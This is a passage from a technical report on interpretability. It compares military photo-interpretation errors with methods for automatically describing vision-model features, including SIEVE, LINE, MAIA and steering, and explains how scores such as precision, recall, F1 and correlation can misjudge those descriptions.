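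Reporting only the chosen word can also mislead readers. Someone who reads "missile" will probably assume the interpreter thinks the object is a missile, when the interpreter thinks there is a 70% chance it isn't. A report made this way should include the probabilities, so that a reader with different priorities can make a different choice.

It is also difficult to establish how serious different errors are. When researchers asked officers to score the seriousness of errors in 50 tactical situations, the officers generally treated omissions as the most serious, but their scores did not agree well. They agreed much better when they ranked targets by importance. Still, explicit guidance seems better than a general request. In another study that Birnbaum and colleagues summarised, giving interpreters numerical weights or a minimum level of certainty was more effective than telling them in words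 to emphasise accuracy or completeness.

### When interpreters share a mistake

Answers in the 1962 comparison were more likely to be correct when independent interpreters agreed on them, but only 33% of those answers were correct, so agreement was not enough reason to act on an answer.

In the earlier example with 20 vehicles, the accuracy of agreed answers depends heavily on whether the interpreters make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each interpreter still reports ten lookalikes on average, but five of these are shadows that fool everyone. Two interpreters will then agree on about five real vehicles and just over five false ones. Their agreed answers are 49% accurate, no better than those of one person working alone. The common mistakes in the Army's error keys suggest that such cases exist.

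More evidence doesn't always expose a shared mistake. The Army also used its test with the North Korean convoy to examine the common belief that a second view of an area helps interpreters confirm or reject what they have seen. Ranes described the test in one of the papers that Martinek and Sadacca introduced. Halfway through the test, some groups received photographs from another angle. In the second half, they made almost twice as many new wrong identifications as the groups that kept the same photographs, without making significantly more right ones. They may have used the new view mainly to look for more objects.

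Agreement can also be used to decide which answers are correct. The Army had no historical records for a few of its tactical photographs, so it based the answer key for those entirely on what experienced interpreters agreed they saw. If those interpreters shared a mistake, a student who avoided it would have lost marks. The Army later used agreement for training as well, as Cockrell (1969) described in *Maintaining Target Detection Proficiency Through Team Consensus Feedback*. Birnbaum and colleagues reported that practising with feedback from teammates worked better than practising alone, especially for weaker interpreters. But this feedback could also teach them the team's shared mistakes.

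The same risk exists on a larger scale today. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), which presents an AI model for mapping the Earth, takes some of its tests from a collection of 27,000 plots in the United States that people had labelled by eye. A model could score higher on these tests by repeating the labellers' shared mistakes.

American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion contained an error that agreement between analysts could not have revealed. Analysts saw tanker trucks at suspected weapons sites in satellite images and took them as a sign that Iraq was working with chemical weapons again. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of newly made chemical weapons. In 2005, a presidential commission concluded that analysts had relied too heavily on ambiguous images, and on the trucks in particular. A second analyst who associated these trucks with chemical weapons would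 have identified the truck correctly and drawn the same wrong conclusion from it. To find the mistake, someone had to check how often such trucks appeared at sites unrelated to chemical weapons.

The commission also found that analysts had not realised that apparent growth in activity at the sites might have come from an increase in the number of images. Suppose a truck visits a depot on one day in five, year after year. A satellite that photographs the depot on 10 days one year and 50 days the next will capture the truck about twice in the first year and about ten times in the second. Every sighting is real, and any number of interpreters could confirm it, but the truck is visiting no more often. Analysts would see this only if they divided the number of sightings by the number of days photographed.

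## How are the features of vision models described automatically?

A photo interpreter looks at a photograph and names what is in it. The describer of a model feature gets several images that activate it and has to work out what they have in common. Any small set of images shares many properties, and only some of them affect whether the feature activates.

Usually, another model writes a short description of the images that activate a feature most strongly. Some researchers stop there, while others test the description on further images.

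### The usual routine

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of this method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*. They trained SAEs on two vision models' internal states for about 910,000 CT and MRI images. For each feature they described, they took the 20 images with the highest activations and kept five that differed from one another, presumably to avoid near-copies. MedGemma, a model that handles medical images and text, then wrote the description from these five images and facts such as the type of scan and the part of the body.

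For the test, a separate run of MedGemma received the same five images and five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It ranked the right description first for 83 of 100 features from one vision model and 70 of 100 from the other. Guessing would get about 20 of 100 right. So the descriptions were specific enough to tell features apart, but the test doesn't show whether they hold for new images, because it reused the images they were written from. Wesp and colleagues picked the 100 features whose top images were most consistent in the organs they showed, so the other features would probably do worse.

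Small choices in this routine can change the description. A feature often has a separate activation for each patch of an image, and researchers must combine these into one number to rank whole images. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used the highest value, while *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* used the average. Suppose a picture of a bird has 100 patches, and a feature has an activation of 10 on the patch that shows the beak and 0 on the rest. The same feature has an activation of 1 on every patch of a picture of a lawn. The bird ranks first by highest value (10 to 1), but the lawn ranks first by average (1 to 0.1), so the describer might write "beaks" or "grass" depending on which method the researchers chose.

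Researchers also choose what to show the describer. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports early results in which adding the model's attention heatmaps to the images typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2. The F1 score combines user's and producer's accuracy into one number between 0 and 1. Chiaburu and colleagues gave their describer only written captions of image patches, each with the feature's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The activation scores let the describer compare strong and weak responses, but it can't use any visual details that the captions leave out.

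### From fixed labels to free text

Each early method removed a limitation of the ones before it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) started with a fixed list of about 1,200 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and a dataset in which people had marked where most of these appeared, pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the places in the images where its activation was in the top 0.5%, and compared them with the places that showed each concept. They scored each concept by dividing the area of overlap by the total area that either one covered, so both false claims and omissions lowered the score. They then labelled the neuron with the highest-scoring concept if its score was above 0.04.

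That cutoff is low. If the neuron is active on 100 pixels and the concept covers 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 pixels is enough. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticised the cutoff and noted that even the best examples scored no more than 30%. The criticism is fair, but the method also makes high scores hard to get. If a concept covers 5% of the area, a neuron that counts as active on only 0.5% can't score above 10%, even if the concept is present everywhere the neuron is active.

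Bau and colleagues asked people whether each label fitted most of the highlighted patches. Among neurons that people could interpret, the raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer of one network and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the labels that people had written. The automatic labels did poorly in the first layer partly because the fixed list they were drawn from had too few colours and textures.

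MILAN (2022) replaced the list with free text, generated by a captioning model trained on descriptions written by people. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) write in *LINE* that MILAN often misses broad concepts and gives descriptions that are too specific.

CLIP-Dissect (2023) removed the need for labelled images. It uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image. The user supplies a list of candidate words, which can be the 20,000 most common in English, and for each neuron CLIP-Dissect picks the word that best matches the images that activate it. Making such a list is much easier than labelling images pixel by pixel.

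FALCON (2023) added a comparison with images that activate the neuron only weakly. If the images that activate it most strongly all show a bird on a branch, either the bird or the branch could be the cause. If the weakly activating images show branches too, "branch" is probably the wrong description.

All of these methods work from existing images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an AI agent that runs its own experiments. It can find the images that activate a neuron most, generate and edit images, and revise its hypothesis until it can answer the user's question. In the bird example, it could remove the branch from a picture and see whether the activation fell.

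### SIEVE tests each description on new pictures

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, built a similar kind of test into a fixed procedure called SIEVE. It has three steps:

1. Select. SIEVE records a neuron's activation on every image in the probing dataset and divides the 99th percentile by the median. If the ratio is below 10, SIEVE treats the neuron as having no clear preference and leaves it out. Otherwise it keeps the 20 images with the highest activations.
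2. Hypothesise. It crops each image to the part that activates the neuron most and sorts the crops into groups that look alike. For each group, CLIP picks the two best-fitting phrases from a list. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts can therefore get a description for each.
3. Verify. A text-to-image model draws pictures of each phrase, and SIEVE runs them through the network. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probing images do.

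One neuron in ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier, shows why the last step matters. The images that activated it most strongly suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat. Both phrases came from those images, so studying them more closely might not have shown which phrase fit the neuron better.

Pictures of small round beards passed the threshold at a rate of 0.26, which is 26 times the 1% rate for ordinary images, so beards may still be relevant. Perhaps the text-to-image model gave some of the bearded animals curly coats.

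On the larger ResNet-50, SIEVE's mean activation rate was 86%, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison favors SIEVE because SIEVE discards every description with a rate below the initial mean, then recalculates the mean. For example, five descriptions with rates of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% have a mean of 60%. Discarding the two below 60% raises the mean to 80% without improving any description.

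Without the verification step, SIEVE's mean was 73%, still well above 58%, but SIEVE had also skipped neurons with no clear preference. An Army interpreter who reported only the obvious targets would have gained accuracy in the same way. This may be a good trade for an overseer, since a missing description usually misleads less than a wrong one, as long as the catalogue shows which neurons have no description.

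The activation rate also measures only false claims. A neuron that responds to every kind of curly coat would probably give "poodle" a high rate too, and the test would not show that the neuron also responds to other curly-coated animals.

SIEVE depends on the text-to-image model's ability to generate the right image. Ji and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, and the mean rate was 75%, compared with 84% for one trained on everyday scenes. CLIP-Dissect fell further, from 57% to 43%. The generated pictures looked quite unlike real views from above in perspective and texture.

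### LINE revises descriptions over several rounds

SIEVE can reject a bad description but can't write a better one. Zaigrajew and colleagues' method, LINE, uses each test result to choose what to try next.

LINE begins with a scoreboard of ten labels from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Five are the labels whose images activate the neuron most, and the other five are random. In each round, a language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. A text-to-image model generates five pictures of the concept with varied angles and lighting, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a more general concept to cover the three best ones. LINE then returns the highest-scoring concept.

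Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for one neuron in a ResNet-50 trained to recognise places. These are some of the entries:

| Round | Concept | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | Dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | Barbell | 0.62 |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 |

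A method that stopped at the starting list would have called this a pool table neuron. The language model's first explanation, the pool table's flat surface, failed. It then combined the pool table with the dumbbell and barbell to get "weightlifting". None of the later rounds did better, and two of them only repeated "dumbbell" and "barbell".

The record also shows that pool tables activated the neuron more than dumbbells did, which a reader could not learn from the final label, "weightlifting." Because pool tables have nothing to do with weightlifting, the neuron may respond to two separate things. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that LINE tends to pursue the highest-scoring idea and neglect the others.

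On average across six combinations of model and training data, an image generated from LINE's description of a neuron had a 95% chance of activating it more than an ordinary image did, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect. Much of this gain came before any revision, since taking the best label from the starting scoreboard gave 90%. The language model's proposals scored highest for only about a quarter of the neurons. Using the same image generator to write and test the descriptions helped LINE a little, and its score fell to 93% with a different generator for the writing.

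These tests concern images that should activate the neuron strongly. Zaigrajew and colleagues also had a model rate how well each image in a large dataset fitted the description, and compared the ratings with the neuron's activations. The average correlation was only about 0.05, where 1 would be perfect, so the descriptions predict very little of the full range of activations, although the rating model's errors may be part of the reason. Zaigrajew and colleagues nevertheless concluded that LINE's descriptions fit that range, and LINE did do better overall than the three methods they compared it with.

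In another check, they used an image editor to remove the described object from photographs. Removing a volcano from one and a steam train from another cut the corresponding neurons' activation to almost zero. Other edits failed to remove the object or changed something else in the picture, so someone still had to look at the results.

LINE can also miss a concept that is too different from its starting labels. It never found "graduation attire" for one neuron, apparently because none of the ImageNet labels on the scoreboard led to it. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect difficulties with medical and satellite images, for which good image generators may not exist.

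### Newer agents

LINE repeats one kind of experiment, while an agent such as MAIA can choose among several. The drawback of this flexibility is that the agent sometimes fails to produce a description. In the tests for *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), MAIA produced none on the first run for about 10 neurons in one network and 20 in another, and the researchers had to repeat those runs.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents SAIA, which adds a check on the agent's own conclusions. SAIA looks for the visual attributes that affect how a whole model, such as an image classifier, responds to a concept such as "vase". It then scores its explanation on new images. If the score is poor, it reconsiders the explanation and starts another round of experiments.

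In October 2026, Stammer and colleagues suggested using agents only for the features that matter most. They build classifiers that reach their decisions through a small set of SAE features, often a few dozen, instead of thousands. They argue that matching images to words in a single pass takes little compute but tends to miss counterexamples and the exact boundaries of a concept. An agent can edit images to test whether a feature responds to colour or shape, which would take too much compute for a full SAE but is practical for a few dozen features. They still want a person to check the feature names.

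### Describing a feature by what it does

All the methods so far use the images that activate a feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* instead gives a vision model a blank white image and adds the feature to the model's internal state. The addition is a multiple of the feature's direction *d*, from the SAE formula given earlier, at every position in the image. The researchers then ask the attached language model what the image shows. This method needs no probing dataset.

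For one feature, the top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". Steering produced "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries". The feature was probably active on the branches, and the describer named the bird because it was in the pictures. Photo interpreters use association deliberately, for example when they use coal piles to help identify a power plant, but here it misled the describer.

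The researchers checked how common this mistake was among the 300 features for which the two methods' descriptions differed most in how well they matched the active parts of images. In one model, InternVL3, descriptions based on top images with a heatmap marking the active region named an animal for 125 features that steering described as background. The number fell to 19 when the researchers instead covered everything outside the active region. Because these features were chosen for their large differences, the figures don't show how often the mistake happens in general.

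Descriptions based on steering did worse than those based on top images on most measures. In another model, Gemma 3, an image generated from a steering description had a 68% chance of activating the feature more than a random image did, compared with 79% for descriptions based on top images with heatmaps. Giving the describer both kinds of evidence raised the chance to 84%.

A steering description is a claim about how adding the feature changes what the language model reports. The claim may not hold for ordinary images, where the feature is active in only some places and alongside many other features.

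### What a one-line description leaves unstated

A description can make four kinds of claim about a feature: which inputs activate it, where in the image it is active, what range of activation the description applies to, and how the feature affects the model's output. The table shows which of these each method's descriptions cover.

| Method | Which inputs | Where in the image | Range of activation | Effect on the output |
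|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | A concept from a fixed list | The labelled region | Top 0.5% of places | No |
| MILAN | Free text | No | Strongest images | No |
| CLIP-Dissect | A word from the user's list | No | Strongest images | No |
| FALCON | Words that fit strong images but not weak ones | No | Strongest images | No |
| MAIA | Free text | If the agent tests it | If the agent tests it | If the agent tests it |
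| SIEVE | One or more phrases | No | Top 1% of images | No |
| LINE | A phrase, usually short | No | Highest average activation | No |
| Steering | Only by implication | No | No | What the language model reports |

Some of these methods use location to generate a description. SIEVE and FALCON, for instance, crop the images. But the final phrase includes neither the location nor the range, so someone who reads "curly dense coat" in a catalogue learns only which inputs are supposed to activate the feature.

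Whether a description is right can depend on the activation range it leaves out. On LINE's scoreboard, the average activation was 1.46 for weightlifting and 0.88 for pool tables. The description "weightlifting" covers everything on the scoreboard that activates the neuron if "active" means above 1, but it omits pool tables if "active" means above 0.5. Without a stated cutoff, two people could check the same description against the same data and disagree.

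Some researchers describe more of a neuron's activation range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.12 × lemur + 1.19 × beverage + 0.36 × mammal + 0.44. It also shows example images from different bands of activation. For one neuron, the top 0.01% of images had activations between about 7 and 8.5, while images ranked between the top 1% and the top 10% had activations of roughly 1.2 to 2.6. A description based on the strongest images may not fit the much larger number in the lower band.

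*Letting the neural code speak*, the study of monkey neurons, used a language model to describe the images that excited each neuron most and those that excited it least. It then generated new images from these descriptions and predicted each neuron's response with a model of that neuron. For 98% of neurons in brain area V4, the images meant to suppress the neuron brought its predicted response below the 5th percentile of its normal responses. In V1, an earlier stage of vision, the figure was 56%, so the images that excite a neuron least may sometimes be hard to describe in words. SAE features have no comparable set of least-exciting images, because their activation is zero on most images.

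A feature can respond reliably to something without the model making much use of it, so measuring its effect on the output takes a separate experiment. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raised this objection to Network Dissection. Ji and colleagues ran such an experiment on a ResNet-50 neuron that responded mainly to cats' eyes. When they switched it off, the network got worse mostly at recognising cats and their relatives. This supports the claim that the network uses the neuron to recognise these animals, which can't be inferred from the label "cat eyes" alone.

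Even when a feature has an accurate name and a real effect, a classifier may rely on it for the wrong reason. Stammer and colleagues warn that what the feature detects may merely happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. A reviewer who knows the subject might notice this from the feature's name, but only after learning that the classifier uses the feature.

One-line descriptions usually don't indicate confidence. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* instructs the describer to complete "this neuron activates for ..." in a single sentence and forbids hedging. A describer that might have written "possibly curly coats" has to write "curly coats", so the reader can't tell a guess from a well-supported description.

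## Which tests of a feature description can be trusted?

Readers of a one-line description such as "curly coats" have to rely on whatever score comes with it. SIEVE's 86% and LINE's 95%, both from the last section, measure different things, and neither measures how much of a neuron's activity the description covers.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores and found that most could not distinguish a good description from one that is too narrow or too broad.

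### Two lists of numbers

Nearly all published evaluations of feature descriptions compare two lists. One holds the feature's activation on each image in the probing dataset. The other holds a number for each image that shows whether, or how well, the image fits the description. A score is a formula that turns the two lists into a single number.

Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations differ in four ways: the formula, the judge of whether an image fits the description, the unit being judged (a whole image, a patch or a pixel) and the set of images. The judge can be a person, a model or a set of existing labels. Tests on generated pictures effectively have no judge, because the tester assumes that a picture made from the prompt "poodle" shows a poodle.

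If the description is the claim and the activation is the reference data, the two basic formulas are the mapmakers' measures under other names:

| Photo interpretation | Machine learning | What it measures | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's accuracy | Precision | Share of images fitting the description that activate the feature | False claims |
| Producer's accuracy | Recall | Share of images activating the feature that fit the description | Omissions |

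The names "precision" and "recall" swap places if a researcher treats the feature, rather than the description, as the claim, for example to ask how well a neuron detects dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues call the choice arbitrary, and researchers have chosen differently. A 2015 study by Zhou and colleagues reported as "precision" what this table calls recall. To interpret a report that a description has 90% precision, a reader needs to know whether the researchers treated the description or the feature as the claim.

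### Scoring the "pets" neuron

The imaginary neuron from the start of this report is active on two dogs and a cat, and inactive on a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four descriptions of it get these scores:

| Description | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 67% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |

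Someone who measured only user's accuracy couldn't choose between "dog", "cat" and "pet". Someone who measured only producer's accuracy couldn't choose between "pet" and "animal". IoU, or intersection over union, picks out "pet" because both kinds of error lower it. It divides the number of images that fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. Network Dissection used the same ratio with pixels in place of whole images. The F1 score always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU, because one can be calculated from the other:

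F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)

### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. Both start with a correct description and a list of the images that fit it. The Missing Labels Test randomly deletes half of the labels, which has the same effect as narrowing "pet" to "dog". The Extra Labels Test randomly adds labels until there are twice as many, which is like widening "pet" to "animal". Both changes make the description worse, so a usable score should fall.

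They counted a score as falling only if it dropped by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell for over 90% of features. They ran this test on neurons and other units from several vision and language models, and on simulated features that matched a concept perfectly. For some of the scores, the table gives the share of real units on which each one fell.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passes both tests |
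|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's accuracy (recall) | 99% | 0% | No |
| User's accuracy (precision) | 46% | 100% | No |
| Overall accuracy | 24% | 70% | No |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | No |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | No |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Yes |

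AUC is the chance that an image activating the feature fits the description better than an image that doesn't activate it. Inverse AUC is the chance that an image fitting the description activates the feature more strongly than an image that doesn't fit. AUPRC summarises user's and producer's accuracy over every cutoff for how well an image has to fit. Correlation measures how closely the activations rise and fall with the fit, and cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages.

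The 46% for user's accuracy is about what chance would produce. Deleting labels at random leaves the share of correct claims roughly unchanged, so the score is almost as likely to rise slightly as to fall.

Errors in real descriptions aren't random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with real categories. They replaced each concept with a broader or narrower one from a standard hierarchy of words, and the same five scores passed.

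Passing both tests is necessary but doesn't prove that a score is good. Cosine similarity passed, but it almost completely lost its ability to pick out the right descriptions when the researchers added 1 to every activation, a change that doesn't affect what a feature responds to. None of the other scores changed.

The researchers also compared the scores on units whose correct description they already knew, mainly neurons in a classifier's final layer, each of which stands for one class. They checked whether each score ranked the correct neuron-description pairs above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation did best with 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), F1 and IoU (both 0.81), precision (0.80) and recall (0.67). Precision nearly matched F1, so a score that fails the label tests may still be good at finding the right description in a long list.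 Oikarinen and colleagues warn that final-layer neurons may differ from the hidden ones that people most want described.

### Why rare features cause trouble

Most of the failures happen because features are usually inactive. Suppose a description fits perfectly and the feature is active on a share γ of all images. Removing half the labels lowers overall accuracy by γ/2, and doubling them lowers it by γ. For a feature that is active on one image in 10,000, accuracy falls by only 0.00005 and 0.0001, which is too little to notice. F1 falls by a third in both tests, however rare the feature is. Accuracy's insensitivity matters a great deal for SAEs, because their training pushes features to be rare.

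An invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. A probing dataset has 10,000 images, of which 2,000 show animals. A feature is active on the 100 images that show an animal with a curly coat, and 20 of those show poodles.

| Description | Images that fit | User's accuracy | Producer's accuracy | Overall accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curly-coated animal | 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
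| Poodle | 20 | 100% | 20% | 99.2% | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Animal | 2,000 | 5% | 100% | 81% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

"Poodle" looks almost perfect by overall accuracy, although it omits four-fifths of the images that activate the feature. F1 and correlation are low for both bad descriptions but, like kappa, they don't show what is wrong. An overseer who sees an F1 of 0.33 can't tell whether the description is too narrow or too broad. Publishing user's and producer's accuracy next to the combined score would be more useful.

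### Generated pictures can pass a narrow description

SIEVE's activation rate, the share of generated pictures that strongly activate a neuron, is a form of user's accuracy. A description can score 100% and still be too narrow, as "poodle" would be for a feature that responds to every kind of curly coat.

CoSy, a benchmark that Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates pictures from the description and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary images, which it adds as a control set from an existing dataset. It reports two scores. The inverse AUC is here the chance that a generated picture activates the neuron more than a control image does, and LINE's 95% is a score of this kind. The other score is the mean activation difference between the two groups. Both scores failed the Missing Labels Test.

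The control images don't help distinguish "poodle" from "curly-coated animal" as a description of the feature. About 1% of them show curly-coated animals and activate the feature. If all active images have the same activation, a generated poodle beats 99% of the controls and ties with the other 1%. Its score is 0.995 if a tie counts as half a win. A generated picture of any other curly-coated animal gets the same score, so the two descriptions score equally.

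Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this leniency is in a way deliberate. The tester assumes that no control image fits the description, but nobody has checked, and some do fit. A stricter score would penalize a correct description when the feature activates on those images. Researchers who use unchecked controls therefore need a score that tolerates missing labels, but such a score also tolerates descriptions that are too narrow.

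This may partly explain why LINE's descriptions did well on generated pictures but had an average correlation of only about 0.05 with activations across a whole dataset. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran the correlation test partly because CoSy fails the label tests, and they accept that CoSy may favour specific concepts.

Their comparison also shows that the choice of test can change which method scores higher. Describe-and-Dissect is an older method that captions crops of the top images and summarises the captions. Zaigrajew and colleagues criticise it for vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". On two networks trained to recognise places, it scored well below LINE on CoSy (0.85 against 0.93, and 0.84 against 0.94) but above LINE on correlation (0.064 against 0.051, and 0.057 against 0.036). All four correlations are tiny, so neither method described these neurons well.

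A test on generated pictures also needs a baseline, because ordinary images sometimes activate a feature too. In *Letting the neural code speak*, pictures generated to excite individual monkey neurons pushed the predicted response above the 95th percentile for 96% of neurons in area V4. Random images did so for only about 10%, which is the main reason the 96% is impressive.

Generated images are still useful for half of a test. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring user's accuracy on generated images and producer's accuracy on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score. Huang and colleagues had already done this for language models in 2023. Alternatively, a model could judge whether each image, including the controls, fits the description, which avoids assuming that the controls don't fit.

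### Top images can pass a broad description

The most common human test can accept descriptions that are too broad. Researchers show people the images that activate a feature most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. For a feature that responds to curly-coated animals, "animal" fits every image shown, so it passes. The raters never see the 1,900 animals that leave the feature inactive.

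This is a test of producer's accuracy, and only for the strongest activations. It is popular because it takes few judgements. In the curly-coat example, raters need to judge at most 100 images, while a full test would take 10,000 judgements, nearly all on images that neither fit the description nor activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues knew of no human study that had used a score passing their tests. The human ratings of Network Dissection's labels were the same kind of test, so they can't show whether those labels were too broad.

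A description can fit every top image and still be too broad. A feature that responds only to birds in flight may be described as "birds". Or the description may name something irrelevant that all the top images share, such as a branch, even though branches also appear in thousands of images where the feature is inactive.

Top images can also mislead people about whether a feature has a simple meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that neurons in the language model BERT seemed easy to interpret from their top examples in one dataset but appeared to do something completely different in another. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to the choice of dataset and partly to looking only at the top examples.

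### Mixing top and random images

Many researchers compromise by testing a description on some top-activating images and some random ones. The random images can show that a description is too broad, but the mix makes a rare feature look common, which changes the scores.

In the curly-coat example, suppose a tester takes 25 of the active images and 25 random ones. The random images will probably include about five animals and none with a curly coat. "Animal" then fits 30 images, of which 25 are active, so its user's accuracy appears to be 83% instead of 5%. Its correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.82. "Poodle" fits about five of the active images and none of the others, for a correlation of 0.33. "Poodle" is the better description on the full dataset, but "animal" scores much higher in the mixed sample.

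Oikarinen and colleagues tested this kind of sample with 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation had passed both tests on the full data, but on this sample it fell for only 60% of real units when they doubled the labels. For a simulated feature active on 1% of images, it fell only 23% of the time. The expected figure is about 22%, because doubling the labels adds a false label to about one inactive image in a hundred, so 25 random images have a 78% chance of containing no false labels.

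Huang and colleagues had already found that some descriptions of language-model neurons had very high correlations on mixed samples but rather low F1 scores. The sampling bias would explain the difference.

Testers can keep the mixed sample if they weight each image by the number of images it represents, as with the marsh map. In the example, this lowers the user's accuracy of "animal" back to about 5%. The correction is easy, but it depends on a handful of random images, so the estimate will be rough unless the random part of the sample is large.

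### Simulation scoring comes to vision

A description ought to let someone who knows nothing else about a feature predict when it will be active. Simulation scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models, tests this directly. One model writes a description of a neuron, and then a model acting as a simulator uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each piece of a new text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

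Text comes in separate words, but images have no such obvious units. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on image patches and translated the patches into words:

1. They divided each image into a grid of 16 squares, and a captioning model described the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
2. For each feature, they found the ten images with the highest average activation. A language model read the captions and activations for five of these and wrote a description.
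3. The simulator, which was the same language model, read this description and the captions for the other five top images and five random ones. It predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for each of the 160 squares.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

For one feature in an SAE trained on bird photographs, the model wrote that it responded to green vegetation, especially the textures, veins and shapes of leaves, grass and plants. The simulator's predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with the real activations. It predicted 9 for several squares whose real activation was 5, but correlation doesn't fall when predictions are too high by a constant factor. A good score therefore means that the simulator got the pattern of activations right, but not necessarily their strength.

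Most features did worse. The researchers tried three kinds of SAE on three vision models and three image collections, 27 combinations, and scored up to 200 features in each. The averages ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the squares, the average for one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, which shows that the predictions depended on what was in the images.

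The score also depended on the language model. On that same SAE, it averaged 0.20 with the smallest version of Google's Gemma 4 and 0.35 with a version about six times larger. The features were the same, so a low score can result from a poor describer or simulator as well as from a feature that is hard to describe. The captions also lose information, which can lower the score. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes.

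They checked the score against people in a small survey, with 16 participants left after they removed unusable responses. Participants studied one feature for branches and one for water. They saw the actual images and predicted activations on a simpler scale of low, medium and high. The language model did better than the average participant on both features, with 0.66 against 0.51 for branches and 0.88 against 0.63 for water.

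The images that were hard for the model also tended to be hard for people. Across 14 images, the correlation between the model's scores and the participants' was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Both features had fairly obvious meanings, so the survey couldn't show whether the score identifies features that people find confusing.

The sample is another weakness. It mixes five top images with five random ones, the same kind of sampling that made correlation fail the Extra Labels Test. Scoring squares instead of whole images should help, because even a top image contains squares where the feature is weak, and a broad description may wrongly cover them. Nobody has measured how much it helps. Chiaburu and colleagues noticed that the most common words in their descriptions were rather generic, so broad descriptions are a practical concern.

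### Standard scores disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared their score with six that researchers commonly report for SAEs. Most of these describe the SAE's structure, such as how accurately it rebuilds the model's internal state, how many features are active at once and how similar its learned directions are to one another. The monosemanticity score comes closer to measuring meaning, because it measures how much the images that activate a given feature resemble one another.

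Only three pairs of these scores had a correlation stronger than 0.6, though they should all rise and fall together if they reflect how interpretable an SAE is. Only one of the three correlations went in the direction the researchers expected. Even these correlations may reflect little more than the differences between the three kinds of SAE, because the share of active features was almost constant within each kind, at about 50%, 20% and 0.8%.

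The simulation score did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures. One SAE's reconstruction explained 95% of the variation in its model's internal state, but its average simulation score was 0.02. The SAE with the highest simulation score, 0.43, had one of the lowest monosemanticity scores, 0.001. The SAE with the highest monosemanticity score had a simulation score of only 0.16.

These disagreements can change the answer to a basic question, such as whether an SAE makes a model easier to interpret. Chiaburu and colleagues compared the features of one SAE with the raw numbers it was trained to rebuild. In the final layer, the SAE's features had the better simulation score (0.35 against 0.28), but the raw numbers had the better monosemanticity score (0.060 against 0.050). A researcher could have argued for either side by choosing which score to report.

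When the scores disagree, they can't all be good measures of the same thing, but the disagreement doesn't show which to drop. To find out, researchers need a case where they already know the answer.

### Comparing trained and untrained SAEs

An SAE with random weights has learned nothing, so an interpretability score should be clearly lower for it than for a trained SAE. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested several scores this way in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations.

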